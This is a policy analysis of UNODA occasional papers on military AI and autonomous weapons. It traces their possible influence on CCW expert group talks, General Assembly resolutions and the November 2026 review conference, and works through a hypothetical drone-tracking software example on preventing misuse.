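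People can misuse almost anything, and No. 42 gives the example of the Islamic State group's preference for Toyota pick-up trucks. According to No. 42, AI differs because it lets less skilled people carry out sophisticated attacks, lets attackers work on a larger scale and may create new kinds of harm. In an experiment the paper also describes, AI identified 40,000 potentially lethal molecules in six hours. These were only candidates on a computer, and anyone who wanted a weapon would still have had to make one of them.

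### The steps, applied to a drone

The handbook has a practical chapter, UNODA's *Responsible innovation for peace and security* (2025), subtitled "a how-to guide". In the companion report, Boulanin and colleagues describe responsible innovation as a sequence of steps that developers should take before release. Developers identify the risks and benefits of their work, evaluate how likely and how large they are, and use the findings to guide or limit the design.

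Commercial drones are a useful case because their misuse has already happened. Many can navigate by themselves and follow a person or an object, which helps with filming. The market leader, DJI, says it opposes any use of its drones as weapons, but armed forces have used them on a massive scale in Ukraine.

Suppose a small team is writing software that keeps a drone's camera on a moving skier. To identify the risks, the team would ask who else might want the software, and would soon think of someone using it to make a drone carrying explosives follow a soldier. The team would judge this misuse likely, because fighters already adapt such drones. The scale of the misuse would depend on how cheap the software was, how well it worked on other drones and whether anyone could download it.

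The team could reduce the risk by keeping the tracking code private, tying it to the camera of one drone, or making it follow only someone carrying a paired beacon. The beacon would cost a skier little and would make the software much less useful for attacking strangers. Publishing the code with a licence that forbids military use would be easier, but is unlikely to restrain an armed group. None of these measures would stop a well-funded army from writing its own tracker.

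The evaluation step is the weakest, because developers often guess wrong about misuse. Before releasing two early language models, OpenAI looked mainly for malware and misleading political content, and did not expect people to use the models for spam about a dubious medical product. Large companies now test their models with standard questions and "red teams", people who try to make a model do harm. But red teams are expensive and the field has no agreed standards for them.

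Experts' backgrounds also affect how they judge risks. Boulanin and colleagues asked a small group of invited specialists to rate their concern about misuse from 0 to 5. Fourteen of 15 gave a 5 to political misuse, nine of 15 to cyberattacks, and one of 14 to physical attacks. Boulanin and colleagues also noticed that AI researchers tended to stress what was new about a threat, while specialists in fields such as biosecurity compared it with older ones. A developer working alone could easily miss one of these perspectives.

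The companion report also includes the handbook's definition of responsible AI, which requires a system to be safe, secure, legal, ethical, trustworthy, and socially desirable and sustainable. "Secure" covers protection from misuse as well as from hacking, so a tracker that never lost a skier could still fail to meet the definition if it were open to misuse.

Small companies told the project that they rarely treated military or malicious use as a priority and felt less equipped than large ones to deal with it. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that the AI community cannot manage these risks alone. They want governments to set minimum standards and coordinate them internationally, because a company that holds back a risky feature may lose customers to one that doesn't.

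### Three ways to frame the same drone

The three papers would each treat the drone differently. In No. 30, the main issue would be whether it can select and attack a soldier without a person's decision. That narrow question connects directly to the rules on attacks and gives diplomats something definite to negotiate about. However, it mostly excludes cases where an operator approves the target, even if the operator is relying on bad advice from a computer.

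No. 42 covers that operator, the intelligence that led to the target, and the estimate of civilian deaths. It also includes uses of AI that protect people. But this makes the subject very large. A state can imagine banning a type of weapon, but a rule for "AI in the military domain" has to cover maintenance schedules as well as missile strikes, so it would probably have to be vague or have many parts.

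No. 45 examines the role of the team that wrote the tracking software, who could easily have changed it before anyone attached explosives. Diplomats have largely neglected this stage. Boulanin and colleagues observe that the talks under the CCW and at the REAIM summits concentrate on military AI, while the UN's Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology, excludes military uses. These efforts can therefore miss civilian technology that ends up in a war.

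The handbook's approach offers little guidance on what commanders owe civilians, or on governments that deliberately develop military AI. Its idea of misuse also depends on what the creators intended. Boulanin and colleagues report that OpenAI, Google and Meta are no longer reluctant to take military contracts. If a company sells an army its model for choosing targets and the army uses it that way, this isn't misuse in the handbook's sense, even if many civilians die.

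## How far did UN debates take up the papers?

The papers reached people who take part in UN debates on military AI, but showing that they changed those debates is much harder. Delegates may receive a paper without reading it. A citation is better evidence of influence, but diplomats also cite papers to support views they already held. An agreed text may resemble a paper only because both drew on the same earlier source. A record of someone changing a text or position because of a paper would prove influence.

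### No. 30 at the first session

The GGE almost didn't meet in 2017. States had planned the first session for April and then for August, but the CCW's president cancelled it because parties had not paid their contributions (Wareham 2018, *Report on Activities*, Campaign to Stop Killer Robots). Brazil, which owed most of the money, paid later in the year. The session opened on Monday 13 November with 86 countries taking part, four days after UNODA announced Occasional Paper No. 30.

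Amandeep Gill, who wrote the volume's introduction, chaired the session. Anja Kaspersen, the director of UNODA's Geneva branch, gave an opening statement on behalf of Izumi Nakamitsu, who wrote the foreword. But delegates had one working day to read the volume's 61 pages. States had also already submitted nine working papers, which can hardly have drawn on the volume unless someone circulated drafts.

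None of the five chapter authors was among the 24 experts on the session's four panels, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The panels included Kathleen Lawand of the Red Cross, Kerstin Vignard of UNIDIR, and Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI, who later co-wrote No. 45. Paul Scharre's think tank and Neil Davison's employer, the Red Cross, spoke from the floor, but the list of speakers doesn't name their representatives, so either author may have spoken.

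The panels dealt with technology, military effects, and law and ethics, much like the chapters of No. 30. This similarity is more likely due to Gill than to the volume, since the organizers must have invited most of the experts before 9 November.

The session's report concluded that IHL applies fully to all weapon systems, including LAWS, and that states remain responsible for deploying them. It also warned that the GGE's work should not hamper civilian research, according to dig.watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*. Wareham reports that states argued most over the topics for 2018. They agreed to discuss how to characterize LAWS, how people and machines interact, and what policy options existed. Gill had asked in No. 30 for agreement on terms before policy, and the topics follow that order. But Gill also drafted the session's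 report, so the idea could have reached delegates without the paper.

### Citations and a traceable suggestion

Only states may submit working papers to the CCW, so an Occasional Paper cannot itself become a GGE document. It can enter the record only if a state or a UN report cites it.

Other organizations have worked closer to the drafting. UNIDIR (2023) lists a resource paper on states' proposals about LAWS, which covers eleven themes and has an annex of excerpts. That is more immediately useful to negotiators than five essays.

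Outsiders can trace some of the Red Cross's influence on the GGE. In 2025 China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the GGE's description of the weapons. Most other states wanted to drop it, partly because it might exclude weapons that injure people or destroy property. As a compromise, the GGE explored adding text to clarify that a weapon isn't excluded just because it can be used without killing anyone. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, trace the proposal to a suggestion from the Red Cross and report that it received widespread support. A claim that No. 30 shaped a GGE text would need similar evidence.

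Bruun and colleagues' account of the GGE's 2025 meetings cites official documents, SIPRI studies and Reaching Critical Will's reports, but no Occasional Paper. Palayer and Boulanin co-wrote No. 45, so they know the series. Still, this is one institute's account of one year, and No. 30 was already eight years old. A count of citations across working papers, Secretary-General's reports and scholarship would be better evidence, though it would miss delegates who used a paper without citing it.

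### Similar wording

Several texts that states have agreed resemble passages in Davison's chapter, and the most recent one differs from it in an interesting way.

| What states agreed in the GGE | What Davison wrote in No. 30 |
|---|---|
| 2019: people must keep responsibility, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines" | People cannot transfer their legal duties or accountability to a machine |
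| 2023: states should, when necessary, limit a weapon's types of target and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation | Operational parameters include the type of target, time frame, environment and mobility |
| 2026: LAWS can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" | Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets, whether or not anyone dies |

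The 2023 text is the closest match to Davison's seven parameters. Both lists include the type of target, and "duration" means the same as Davison's "time frame". Geographical scope corresponds roughly to mobility, because a weapon that cannot move covers less ground. Scale has no exact counterpart in Davison's list.

This match doesn't show that the GGE borrowed from No. 30, because the Red Cross made the same case to states in its own papers. Its 2021 position on autonomous weapons recommended limits on the duration, geographical scope and scale of their use, which is closer to the GGE's wording than anything in the 2017 chapter. States may also have reached part of the idea on their own, since armed forces already confined missile defences to certain targets and places.

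The agreed 2026 text differs from Davison's definition in No. 30 on two disputed points, whether or not delegates had that paper in mind. It lists identifying a target separately from selecting one, and it refers to loss of life. Davison counts identification as part of selection, as did most states in the 2025 debate, including New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. India, Japan and Singapore wanted identification listed as a separate function that a weapon must have to meet the definition, partly to keep guided missiles out of the talks.

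### No. 42 and the General Assembly

The circumstantial evidence that UN debates took up No. 42 is stronger. The paper, which Korea funded, recommended a UN mechanism for military AI. Six months later, in December 2024, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain, which Korea and the Netherlands had put forward. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to gather the views of states and others, and his 2025 report was the first by a Secretary-General on the subject. UNODA also held a series of dialogues on military AI, again with Korean funding. The Assembly then agreed to convene informal exchanges, planned for Geneva in June 2026.

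The same government and the same UN office were involved at several points in this sequence, so the paper's ideas could easily have influenced the resolution. But Korea was interested in military AI well before June 2024. It had co-launched the REAIM call to action in 2023, the year from which Bruun and colleagues date policymakers' growing attention to the subject. Korea may have paid for the paper because it already wanted the UN to act, in which case the same policy led to both the paper and the resolution.

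The procedure also had a precedent. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on LAWS in 2023, and the Secretary-General reported on LAWS in 2024. Resolution 79/62 of December 2024 then led to two days of informal consultations in New York in May 2025, which 96 states attended. Military AI went through much the same steps about a year later, and a diplomat could have copied them without reading No. 42. A sponsor's statement that the paper had prompted the military AI resolution would be good evidence of influence.

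The outcome also falls short of what Beyza Unal and Ulysse Richard recommended, because informal exchanges let states compare views but are not a standing mechanism. Bruun and colleagues describe many of the UN's 2025 discussions of AI and security as still exploratory, with states working on terminology and identifying their main concerns.

Any use of No. 45, a handbook, is probably mainly in courses and laboratories. Its subject advanced at the UN in 2025, when states agreed to set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, but they had already promised such a panel in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, before the handbook appeared.

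### What states still disagreed about in 2025

The GGE's last mandate, which ran from 2024 to 2026, was to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature", so delegates could draft rules without first deciding whether those rules would be legally binding. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, kept a draft that delegates reviewed and revised at each session. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), carried a warning that no part of it had consensus until delegates agreed on the whole text.

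Support was growing for a two-tier structure, in which states would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons systems that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law and regulate the rest. States did not agree on which weapons belonged in which tier.

Most states endorsed the chair's phrase, "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but participants disagreed about its legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross argued, as Davison had in 2017, that IHL already implicitly requires such control. The United States accepted it as useful guidance on how to comply, but denied that it was an existing legal requirement. India and Israel also had reservations, for example about whether the phrase would require human control at the design stage as well as during use.

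Some states say existing law is enough and the GGE should keep to technical exchanges and clarify how the law applies. They are right that a commander who launches an indiscriminate attack already breaks the law, whatever the weapon. But states disagree about what existing law requires on human control, so relying on it leaves each armed force to apply its own reading. A treaty could settle the question, at least for the states that joined it.

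States' positions have changed since 2017. Wareham reports that at the first session 22 states wanted a ban, the United States and the United Kingdom thought it too early for one, and France and Germany preferred a non-binding political declaration. In September 2025 Brazil read out a statement in which 42 CCW parties, including France and Germany, said they were ready to negotiate an instrument based on the chair's text. The statement didn't specify whether the instrument should be binding. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (Automated Decision Research, 2026) counts 76 states in favour of negotiating on that basis as of 4 September 2026. Seventy of them were CCW parties, a majority of the membership.

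### The GGE's final report

The GGE held its last session under this mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On the final day, opposition from the United States and Russia still made agreement doubtful (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). The group nevertheless adopted a report, which nearly 130 countries backed, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). For the first time, countries had a consensus text of elements for an instrument, with a common characterization of LAWS, though states could still define LAWS differently in a treaty.

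Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty, criticizes the report in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) for not fully reflecting the progress made in the talks, but considers it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

The characterization may also be broader than it looks. In EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari points out that earlier drafts described weapons and components that were "functionally integrated". Sari reads that phrase as covering only components the weapon needed to work. A weather station that sent data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without the data. The final text refers instead to weapons and components "operating together". The chair told delegates that the two phrases meant the same thing, but Sari doubts it.

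A drone's camera might supply images to an analysis program, which passes a target to a missile launcher. On a literal reading, the camera and the program may be parts of an autonomous weapon because they can contribute to the attack. They might then need an Article 36 review, and Sari finds it unclear whether states intended this. This reading would bring some of the supporting software that concerned Unal and Richard into talks that had been about weapons.

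### The review conference of November 2026

The GGE's mandate was ending, so the CCW's parties had to decide what to do next at their Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wanted a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and any whose effects people cannot adequately understand, predict or control. According to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia. The 130 must include states outside the CCW, which has only 128 parties.

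At the conference itself, about 100 states supported binding rules on a short timetable, according to Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened to their proposal. Løvold favours a treaty and is scathing about the result.

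Early in the week a clear majority backed a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening delegates had put all its operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", then a protocol again, and then an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

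The states agreed to develop an instrument within two years without deciding whether it would be binding. The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called this a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

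### Consensus and the alternatives

No. 47, published nine months earlier, reviews the practice of consensus since 1978, mainly in talks on nuclear and conventional arms. It does not offer a legal definition of consensus. UNODA presents the paper as an aid to states weighing progress on disarmament against the legitimacy that comes with consensus.

At the review conference, any of the 128 parties could block the mandate, so the states least willing to accept new rules had the most power over its wording. But the United States, Russia and Israel, which produce many of the weapons at issue, all accepted the weak result. A strict treaty would not bind them unless they joined it.

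States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW. They could also use the General Assembly, where decisions don't need consensus. States negotiated the 1997 convention on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 convention on cluster munitions outside the UN, but the United States, Russia and Israel have joined neither. Bruun and colleagues report that in 2025 most states still regarded the CCW as the most suitable forum for the time being. After the November conference, some observers and former military officials said states should be prepared to consider a new process elsewhere.
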